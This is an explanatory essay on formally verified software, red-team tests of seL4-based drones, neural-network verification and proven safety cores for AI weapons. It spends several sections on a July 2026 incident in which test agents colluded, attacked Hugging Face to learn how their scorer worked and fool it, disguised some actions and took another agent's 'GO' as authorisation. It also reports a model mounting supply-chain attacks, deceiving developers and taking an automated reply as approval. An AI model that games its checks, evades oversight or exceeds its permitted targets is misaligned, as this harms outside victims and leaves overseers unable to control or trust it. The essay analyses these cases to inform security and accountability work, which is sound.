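*Formal verification* is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. For example, a routine that decides whether a drone may obey an order to climb could be required to accept the order only if the drone's current height plus the climb does not exceed a ceiling. Suppose the drone measures height in whole centimetres, the ceiling is 12,000 (120 metres) and the drone is at 10,000.

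The obvious program adds the climb to the height and compares the total with the ceiling. But an ordinary 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and on most computers a total above that limit wraps around to a large negative number. If someone orders a climb of 2,147,483,000 centimetres, the total is negative and therefore below the ceiling, so the program accepts the order. Only 10,000 of the 4.3 billion possible orders cause this, so random tests would rarely find the mistake, but an attacker could send one on purpose.

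Anyone who tries to prove this program correct will find the mistake, because the proof requires the computer's total to equal the true total. The fix is to accept the order if the climb is no more than the ceiling minus the height. If the height is between zero and the ceiling, the difference is too, so it can't wrap around. Adding the height to both sides of the comparison then gives exactly the specification. This argument covers every possible order at every permitted height, and a program called a *proof checker* can confirm each step.

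The proof doesn't cover the altimeter. If the drone is really at 11,500 but the altimeter reads 10,000, the program will accept a climb of 2,000 and the drone will fly above the ceiling, even though the program is working as proven.

### The seL4 kernel and its 200,000 lines of proof

An operating system's *kernel* controls which memory and hardware each program can use. Its own access is unrestricted, so a security hole in it can give an intruder control of the whole computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. They kept the kernel to 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language by leaving most jobs, including control of devices such as cameras, to ordinary programs outside it.

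The team first wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do. They then proved that a detailed design always follows the specification, and that the C code always follows the design. Most of the work in the first proof went into *invariants*, facts that must remain true while the kernel runs. For example, a reference to one kind of object must never point to another kind. If an invariant is true when the kernel starts and no operation can make it false, it stays true however many operations programs request and in whatever order, so a finite proof can cover an unlimited number of situations.

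If its assumptions hold, the proof shows that the kernel can't crash, get stuck in a loop or, as FFmpeg did, write outside its own memory. Other people's use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects before the team began checking the C code in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144.

Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. Proving it took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. At that rate, proving the 5 million lines in the earlier weapon example would take about 4,000 person-years, and probably more, because parts of a large program affect each other in more ways. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer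 than 5,000 experts in such methods worldwide.

AI could plausibly make proofs much cheaper. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it, so the owner doesn't have to trust the AI. Older kinds of automation have helped a lot. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a test of programs that solve the logic puzzles many proofs depend on. The best program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds on the same computer. But the published costs of seL4 predate today's AI models, so they can't show how much AI would save on a kernel. AI would help less with the specification, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong requirement.

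Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to think about. The proof also relies on assumptions about everything beneath the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current ones, which include working hardware that nobody has tampered with, correct assembly code and correct start-up code. On some types of processor, the team no longer has to assume that the compiler works correctly. The proof that secrets can't leak doesn't cover an intruder who works them out from how long operations take.

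The proof assumes that devices able to write directly to memory, without going through the processor, are absent or don't misbehave. This assumption matters particularly for AI-driven weapons because cameras and the chips that run neural networks often write to memory this way. A weapon-maker therefore needs either proven software to control those devices or extra hardware to confine them. The proofs also cover only some processors and configurations, so an owner who installs seL4 may not have a proven kernel.

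Some of the best support for such proofs comes from an outsider's tests of CompCert, a compiler that its author had proved correct. As Fisher and colleagues recount, John Regehr used random programs to find 325 bugs in various compilers. A few were in CompCert, all in parts that the proof had assumed to be correct. With six years' worth of computer time, he found none of the errors in CompCert's proven middle that he had found in every other compiler.

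### What the red team could reach

HACMS started with a small quadcopter and then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots. Professional testers first had six weeks to attack the original versions, with access to all the documentation and the source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. They gained enough control of the Little Bird to be able to crash it or send it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to attack.

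The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right cryptographic credentials, and that an attacker could not corrupt its memory. The testers had another six weeks and the new source code, but failed to break in by radio. The rebuilt quadcopter still lacked about a fifth of its satellite navigation features, so the comparison slightly favours the new version.

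In the next, harder test, engineers put the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to contain holes, and ran it beside the critical software on top of seL4. They gave the testers full administrator access to the Linux part of the computer, so the testers did not have to find a hole in Linux first. The testers could wreck the camera software, and did so on the quadcopter in flight, but after six weeks they had not escaped from Linux or disturbed the flight of either aircraft.

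They failed because of how seL4 controls access. A program can use another program's memory, or a device, only if it has permission, and the kernel stores permissions where programs can't alter them. On the quadcopter, the camera's partition could send messages to one small component, which also checked the credentials on orders from the ground. Only that component held the secret keys and could send orders to the flight computer. An intruder who controlled everything in the camera's partition still couldn't read the keys or send a command to the motors. On an unprotected quadcopter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, testers got in through a flaw in the camera, replaced the keys and flew the aircraft back to their own base.

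In February 2017, the Little Bird flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main mission computer. DARPA says two test pilots were on board. The attack damaged some subsystems, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls. By then the helicopter also had a *geofence*, a proven routine that overrides other software to keep an aircraft inside a set area.

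These are unusually good results. The testers had much longer than most of the teams in GAO's 2018 review, and they started with access that a real attacker would have to gain. But people who ran the programme or built its software wrote most of the public accounts, and failed attacks alone can't show that no hole exists. The case is still strong because the proof covers every request a program can make to the kernel, and the tests could have exposed a mistake in the proof's assumptions or in how engineers connected the parts.

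### What nobody had proved

DARPA says the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods". Much of that code was in a language that prevents memory errors, which is valuable but weaker than a proof that the code does the right thing. The seL4 developers write that most of the software on these aircraft had no such proof. They had theorems about the kernel and how the system kept its parts separate, but the argument that this made the whole aircraft secure was still informal.

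The programme's main tests also excluded attackers with physical access to the aircraft, hardware attacks and jamming. An enemy who steals a valid key can send orders that pass every proven check. False navigation signals also get past a geofence, because it can only compare the position it receives with the boundary.

The Little Bird could lose its camera software and keep flying safely, because the pilots and the flight computer didn't need it, but an AI-driven weapon like the Molniya needs its camera software to choose the target. Separation would stop an intruder in that software from reaching the motors directly, but he could still report a false target, and the proven parts of the weapon would fly the weapon to it. The Little Bird's mission software checked the data it received from the camera. Such a check can reject a malformed message, but it can't distinguish a well-formed message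 that wrongly reports a tank from a correct one.

To prove that the camera software recognises tanks, someone would need a specification of "tank" that gives the right answer for every possible picture, including a half-hidden tank in snow and a wooden decoy. Nobody can write such a specification in words or formulas, which is why developers train a model on examples instead.

### What researchers can prove about a neural network

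Researchers mostly prove a narrower property called *local robustness*. They start with a picture that the model classifies correctly and prove that no change within a set limit will alter the answer. The proof is short for the linear truck detector described earlier, which applies weights of ±0.01 to 10,000 pixels and gives the truck picture a score of +0.6. Changing every pixel by at most *e* can lower the score by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × *e*, or 100*e*. If *e* is below 0.006, the score stays above zero, so no such change can hide the truck.

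Real networks are harder because they have many layers. A simple method calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could have, then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how the calculated ranges can be too wide. Suppose *a* and *b* each lie between −1 and 1. One unit calculates *a* + *b*, a second calculates *a* − *b*, and a third adds the two results. The third unit's value is always 2*a*, so it lies between −2 and 2. But the method treats the first two units as independent, each with a range of −2 to 2, and calculates a range of −4 to 4 for the third. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

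Better methods keep track of how the units depend on each other. If that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases. Many networks use units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit whose input could be either positive or negative creates two cases. Forty such units could require about a trillion cases. Good programs avoid most of them, but in general the work required in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network.

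An annual contest compares the programs that do this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), covers seven ranked programs and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists thirteen programs. α,β-CROWN won both years. Both reports call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

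Two of the contest's sets use pictures of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. The V2U drone's camera has 14 megapixels. Recognition software usually shrinks pictures first, but a common size, 640 by 640, still has 100 times as many pixels as the larger contest pictures. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to calculate the ranges for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved that, but made the ranges much looser in deeper networks. A second method kept the ranges exact but cut peak memory use by only 34 to 39 percent. They used it to complete a proof for a larger network that sorts the 32-by-32 pictures.

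Researchers are moving towards verifying the kinds of networks that weapons use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that they have extended verification to object detectors and to *quantised* networks, which store numbers less precisely so that they can run on small computers. Rounding also complicates verification, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and real chips round. The 2026 contest had to tighten its rules because rounding could make two contradictory answers both count as correct.

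Proofs about a network are most useful when its inputs have a plain physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a regular subject of the contest, advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its inputs are a few quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write rules for whole ranges of situations. With images, a proof about one picture of a truck doesn't cover the next truck, or the same truck from the other side. It also doesn't cover a printed patch that completely changes a few pixels, unless someone proves that case separately. A model with a hidden trigger could pass thousands of these proofs if the trigger lies outside the changes they cover.

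### A proven core around an unproven model

Even if nobody can prove that the model chooses the right target, engineers can prove that a small program correctly limits what the model may order. The program has to be the only route from the model to the motors and the warhead, as the credential-checking component was on the quadcopter. HACMS tested this approach with a geofence on the Little Bird, and neither malware loaded during maintenance nor a camera with malware already on it could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

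The table extends the idea to orders that a weapon's model might give. Only the geofence is a tested feature; the other entries are inferred from how such checks work.

| Bad order | Could the core refuse it? | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or attack outside the permitted area | Yes, by comparing position with a boundary | A false position |
| Attack after the permitted time | Yes, by checking a clock | A false time signal |
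| Attack more often than allowed | Yes, by counting | A way to fire without going through the core |
| Attack without a person's approval | Yes, by checking a digital signature | A stolen key or a deceived operator |
| Attack a hospital inside the area | Only if its map marks the hospital | A false position or an outdated map |
| Attack a friendly truck inside the area | No, because it can't recognise the truck | |

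A core can block orders by checking numbers and signatures, which engineers can specify exactly, but it can't block an order that is wrong only because of what is in the picture. At Zaporizhzhia, the crew had sent the drone towards the petrol station, so the strike would probably have been inside any area they had permitted. A core would have helped only if its rules had banned attacks in cities or required a person to approve the target.

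Limits on where and how many times each drone could attack would still make a hijacked fleet less dangerous. In the earlier example, 1,000 drones with six missiles each could make up to 6,000 wrong attacks if their owner never regained control. A core that allowed two attacks per flight would cut that to 2,000 before the drones had to land. But an intruder on the ground station could raise the limit or redraw the boundary before launch, unless changing either required a key kept somewhere else.

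A core gives the enemy another way to disable the weapon. If false signals make a drone appear to be outside its permitted area, a core that works perfectly will stop it from attacking. An owner will usually prefer a disabled drone to one that attacks his own troops, but he may not if the drone is meant to protect a city from incoming missiles.

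## Compromised or misaligned: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

A small proven program can block a forbidden attack whether the order comes from an intruder or from the weapon's own model. But to prevent another such order, the owner has to know whether the system was compromised, meaning an outsider caused it to go wrong, or misaligned, meaning its own unintended aims did.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. This is probably the best-documented case of misaligned AI causing harm, though it didn't involve a weapon.

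### What the agents did and why

An *agent* is an AI model that can take actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI gave its agents a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well they could attack software. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to exploit that flaw to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure.

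Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack.

The agents were supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own programs on dozens of servers and took some private data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under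 control. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a forbidden shortcut to their flags. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. Wijk and colleagues infer from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI places more emphasis on a search for solutions to the tasks. Either way, the attack didn't help the agents pass the test, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

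OpenAI says the agents took actions "that no human directed", and the outside investigation supports this. All or nearly all of the attacking agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that well over 95 percent of the relevant messages came from agents whose records they had. An outsider could in theory have written a few of the rest, but the records show that the attack grew step by step out of the agents' own efforts to cheat.

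OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on the questions it would answer. The company could also remove confidential information from the published report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They can't rule out that it misled them.

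### Four questions

An investigator can tell a compromised system from a misaligned one by asking whose aim the behaviour serves, whether the behaviour would stop if the owner removed any outsider, whether clean copies of the system behave the same way, and whether fixing it means closing a security hole or retraining the model. An "aim" here is the result the behaviour works towards, so a system can have one without feelings or wishes.

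The agents carried out the July attack for their own aim, which was to pass the test. OpenAI had not intended them to do this, but its training had encouraged such behavior. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main attacking model, and that the training then reinforced it.

The agents had no outside controller to remove. On 13 July Hugging Face shut out those still active, but this did not change what they were trying to do. Over the next six days, agents attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of one group of computers.

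A *clean copy* is one that no outsider has altered and that no outsider is deceiving or commanding. Many clean copies behaved the same way in July. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents using the message board as the attack gathered pace soon joined in. These agents influenced each other, but the ones that started the board did so without that encouragement. Other models also cheat. The Decoder reports that the UK's AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five broke the rules in some runs, ranging from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

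An investigator therefore can't settle the matter by running one clean copy. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of AISI's runs. At that rate, ten clean copies would all behave well 26 percent of the time, and an investigator would need 23 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing any cheating. The conditions of the test may matter even more. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding computers during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT. An investigator would need about 2,400 runs to have the same chance of seeing a behaviour a hundred times rarer than Sol's cheating.

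OpenAI is both closing security holes and retraining its models. It has isolated its test computers more strictly and monitors its agents' reasoning more closely. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from anyone without authority. Closing the holes alone could have stopped this attack, but the agents would still have been trying to cheat and might have found another way out.

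The table compares the July attack with four other cases. The entries for those four are inferences from how each kind of failure works.

| Case | Whose aim does the behaviour serve? | Would it stop without the outsider? | Do clean copies behave the same way? | What is the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 attack | The agents' own | There was no outsider | Often, in the same conditions | Retraining, plus closing holes |
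| Spoofed drone | The spoofer's | Yes, although the drone may already be far off course | No | Closing a hole, for example with a better antenna |
| Stolen command login | The thief's | Yes, once the owner cancels the login, unless the thief has left another way in | No | Closing a hole |
| Poisoned model | The attacker's, now built into the model | No | No, if they were trained on clean data | Retraining on clean data, plus closing the route the poison took |
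| Plain malfunction | Nobody's | There is no outsider | Yes for a design fault, no for a broken part | Fixing the part or the design |

Unlike a malfunctioning system, a misaligned one can look for ways around an obstacle. A drone with a jammed rudder, for example, doesn't look for another way to turn left. When Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots, those agents started looking for ways around the block. A human intruder would do that too, so this behavior helps to rule out a malfunction but not an attack.

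*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, accurate sensing and parts whose goals fit those of the whole. An owner can therefore lose control of a drone whose sensing has been spoofed, or of a misaligned agent whose goals don't fit his. The paper also argues that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. This could happen when false signals send a drone into an unknown field, because its owner has lost control of it and the spoofer may have little control over where it lands.

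### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI has tested whether newer models would also attack outsiders without being told to. It put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through a simulated security test before the model's public release and published the results on 28 September. The simulation included an imitation internet with software projects that the model was not permitted to attack. AISI measured how often the model carried out a *supply-chain attack*, which plants harmful code in software that other people later install.

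Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). During these runs, it invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to permit only the listed local systems as targets.

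Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule that a weapon must get approval before attacking is therefore only useful if the weapon can't mistake something else for approval. A program outside the model should check for an authorised person's signature, as the proven core can.

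These results show what Astra could do under test conditions, not how often it would attack in normal use. AISI had switched off the filters that are meant to block such behaviour. Astra may also have detected signs that the environment was simulated. This could have made it attack more often, because nobody would get hurt, or less often, because it might be a test.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In those tests, Astra never strayed outside its permitted target, while Sol did so 48 percent of the time, according to company figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, because a model can stay within its limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another. An army that tests a model on one kind of mission can't assume it will behave equally well on another.

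Agents have also attacked real targets outside the company that made them. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi) reports that AISI could not yet tell whether the agents understood that their targets were real. AISI said one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

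None of this applies directly to a drone like the Molniya, whose detector can't plan an attack on another computer. The risk is greater in command software if an army lets an agent based on a large language model access its network.

### Cases that are both

A poisoned model is both compromised and misaligned. It is compromised because an outsider made it behave as it does, and misaligned because training built a hidden trigger into it, making the attacker's aim its own. The trigger would still work if the owner cancelled the attacker's passwords, or if the attacker died. The owner therefore has to look for a culprit, as after a break-in, and also replace or retrain the model, as with other misaligned models.

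A misaligned agent can also compromise another system. In July, OpenAI's misaligned agents compromised Hugging Face's servers. Closing the security holes in those servers did not change the agents' aims.

The same could happen to a weapon. If a misaligned agent on an army's network took over the command system, the drones might obey it as they would any other intruder. The army could examine every drone and find nothing wrong with its model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models could take over a well-defended simulated company network without human help, though nobody was on duty to respond. Agents may therefore be able to break into a command system. Nobody has reported an agent trying to seize a weapon, and the July agents were only trying to pass a test.

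Prompt injection exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, making it act against its owner. In July 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, by combining ordinary security holes with a hijacking of the AI model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attacker supplied the aim, so the agent was compromised, but the attack worked partly because the model followed instructions from the wrong source.

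Something similar happened between agents in the July attack. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. An investigator who examined only the first agent could reasonably call it compromised, because another agent had talked it into the attack and it might otherwise have stayed out. But nobody outside the group had given it the aim, so an investigator who examined all 700 agents would call the group misaligned.

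Some agents refused to take part, including one that wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Like an army, the agents needed to know who was giving orders. They had trouble with impersonation on their own message board and eventually began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

### Whether an aligned weapon would be secure

Even if a weapon's aims match its owner's, how safe it is from hijackers depends partly on what the owner wants from it. If he mainly wants obedience, the weapon will carry out whatever arrives through its command channel, so it will obey anyone who gains control of that channel. Training it to be more obedient would make it more useful to someone with a stolen login.

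The owner could instead train the weapon to refuse orders he would be unlikely to give, such as one to attack his own headquarters. This might stop a hijacker who gives one. But the weapon would also refuse some genuine orders, because war sometimes requires strange ones. For example, if an enemy captures the headquarters, the owner may want to attack it.

Even a small error rate causes many wrong refusals when false orders are rare. Suppose a fleet of weapons receives 1,000 orders, 10 of them from a hijacker, and refuses 90 percent of the false orders and 2 percent of the genuine ones. It would refuse nine of the hijacker's orders and about 20 of its owner's. Commanders would soon learn that most refusals were mistakes and might demand an override, which a hijacker could also use. The hijacker could also avoid many refusals by giving orders that looked routine, such as moving a patrol a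 few kilometres towards a friendly unit.

During the attack, Hugging Face's staff tried to use American AI models to analyse the intrusion, but the models' safety restrictions got in the way, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). They instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI had deliberately reduced such restrictions for the agents that were attacking the company. The US appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's case against Anthropic had a related worry, that a supplier could build in refusals the military didn't want.

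Letting a weapon refuse an order to attack is safer than letting it refuse an order to stop. An owner could require a signature, a permitted area and the model's agreement before an attack, but let any officer call the attack off. A hijacker with an officer's login could then still ground the fleet, but could not so easily use it against its owner. That is usually the better risk to accept, except when the weapons are defending a city.

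Refusal is also a poor substitute for checking who gave an order. Checking a digital signature can expose a forged order without any judgement of whether the order is sensible, so strange but genuine orders are still accepted. The check fails if the hijacker has stolen the signing key, and the weapon's judgement adds much only in that case. OpenAI's plan to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions may help, but only if the models can tell which instructions are authorised.

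Alignment therefore reduces some risks of hijacking but doesn't make a system secure. Even perfect security wouldn't make agents aligned, because they could still be looking for a way to cheat. But some precautions help whether security or alignment has failed. OpenAI says it strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment" (OpenAI).

### Why it is hard to tell them apart afterwards

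To Hugging Face, the July attack looked much like the work of a human gang. The attackers used stolen credentials, exploited previously unknown flaws and moved from server to server. The company worked out that AI agents were responsible and disclosed this on 16 July, but did not know whose they were. Identifying an attacker as an AI agent also doesn't show whether a person sent it.

The agents' behaviour didn't make it obvious whether they were compromised or misaligned. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously finding out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). A spy who wanted to stay hidden might be just as cautious.

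OpenAI didn't know either. Its security team noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the main attack began. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The outside investigators published their account of the motive on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

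They could identify a motive because they had the agents' written reasoning, which a victim wouldn't normally see. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish an agent's motives and how its training and deployment produced them. Victims can't establish either from their own server logs. Even the maker's records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the records they examined contained actions agents had deliberately disguised. The disguised actions they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. However, better disguises would have been harder to notice.

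Evidence about a weapon would be harder to get. A one-way drone destroys much of its own computer when it explodes, and its detector doesn't record why it selected a target. An investigator with a surviving computer could first look for an order. A valid order that no officer remembers giving would suggest a stolen login. If there was no order, the investigator could compare the recorded position with radar tracks to check for spoofing, and compare the model file with the maker's original to check whether somebody had swapped it. The investigator could then replay the camera recording through a clean model. If the clean model selected the same target, the fault probably lies in the design or training. If it didn't, a hidden trigger is one possible explanation. All of this requires the owner to have kept trustworthy records, and another country would have little reason to believe the results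 unless it could examine those records too.

These doubts make it easier to shift the blame for an attack. An owner whose weapon has killed civilians abroad would rather say that an enemy hijacked it than admit that it was carelessly designed. An owner who ordered the attack could blame a hijacker or the AI. A hijacker would prefer people to blame the AI, so that nobody would look for him. Or he might make it look as if the owner ordered the attack, so that the victim retaliates against the owner.

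Someone may still be to blame for an attack found to result from misalignment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. An army that ignored similar signs in a weapon would bear much of the responsibility for what the weapon did next, even if it hadn't ordered it.

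Governments already face this uncertainty with ordinary computer systems. Help Net Security reports that in September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the same files, Australia would probably have treated the theft as espionage. In December, an AI-powered hack disrupted some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says people watching the recent hacks and outages might wonder whether AI attacks, or even rogue AI, were the common cause.

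A government under attack from a neighbour's drones might have to decide on a response within hours. If somebody had hijacked the drones, retaliating against their owner would punish another victim and might start the war that the hijacker wanted. If the drones were misaligned, accusing a third country of hijacking them would be just as wrong, and the owner's other drones might attack next. The owner can reduce both dangers by immediately grounding every weapon of that type and letting the attacked government verify this. But it may be unwilling to do so during a war, especially if a hijacker's real purpose was to get the fleet grounded.

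## What the rules for autonomous weapons say about hacking

No treaty specifically obliges a government to protect its autonomous weapons from hijackers, or to stop using them after a suspicious attack. The most detailed public rules are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and applies only to the American military. At UN talks in 2019, states agreed on a short guiding principle about hacking, but they have not turned it into law.

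### What the American directive requires

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once activated, and *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its rules for both kinds aim to reduce *unintended engagements*, meaning force used against people or things that commanders did not intend to attack. The directive lists cyberattacks, interference with suppliers, jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure, alongside human error and coding mistakes. Builders therefore have to guard against hijacking as well as malfunction, but they only have to reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level, which the directive doesn't quantify.

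A weapon's protection against tampering and hacking must match the harm an intruder could do with the weapon. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. Testers must run repeated cyber tests and assume that the enemy adapts. When programmers change the software after the main trials, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

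One test requires a weapon's makers to show, before it enters service, that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Meeting this along with the other requirements is hard because each extra check that keeps intruders out of the update system also slows down repairs.

### Who checks, and what falls outside

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Each time, they must verify the weapon's cybersecurity. All of them belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive is internal policy, so enforcing it is mainly up to the department. It gives an important role to DOT&E, the testing office that has since lost most of its civilian staff.

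Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. The Pentagon might have reviewed some weapons in secret, or the exemptions might have covered everything it wanted to build.

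Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, though they must still meet the rules on design and testing. A drone with last-mile autonomy is semi-autonomous because its pilot picks the target. The Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia would have needed the review, because its crew chose no particular target and the directive doesn't count a general class, such as propane tanks, as a selected target group. A drone with last-mile autonomy would also need the review if its makers added a mode in which it picks its own targets when jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

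Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects are also exempt from the senior review. The directive does not cover *cyber weapons*, which attack computers. Vignard reports that the drafters left them out in 2012 because including them would have delayed rules that the Pentagon urgently needed for robots. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, said that other policies covered cyber weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

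The directive also doesn't apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. This may exclude command software such as NGC2, depending on whether officials count it as part of the weapons it directs. If they don't, the senior reviewers could approve a well-protected drone without examining the network that transmits its orders.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision made the review easier to carry out, with a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but added no major new limits on autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

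The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or significantly alter it without the government's approval. The civil liberties group EPIC criticised the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). On hacking, however, the memorandum is stricter than the directive's standard of "acceptable" risk, and probably too strict for any large AI system to meet.

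### What became of the UN principle

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively cruel. Its members endorsed a set of guiding principles in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. A state that considers these safeguards and rejects them as too expensive has still followed the principle. Nobody inspects the weapons, and states face no penalty for ignoring the principle.

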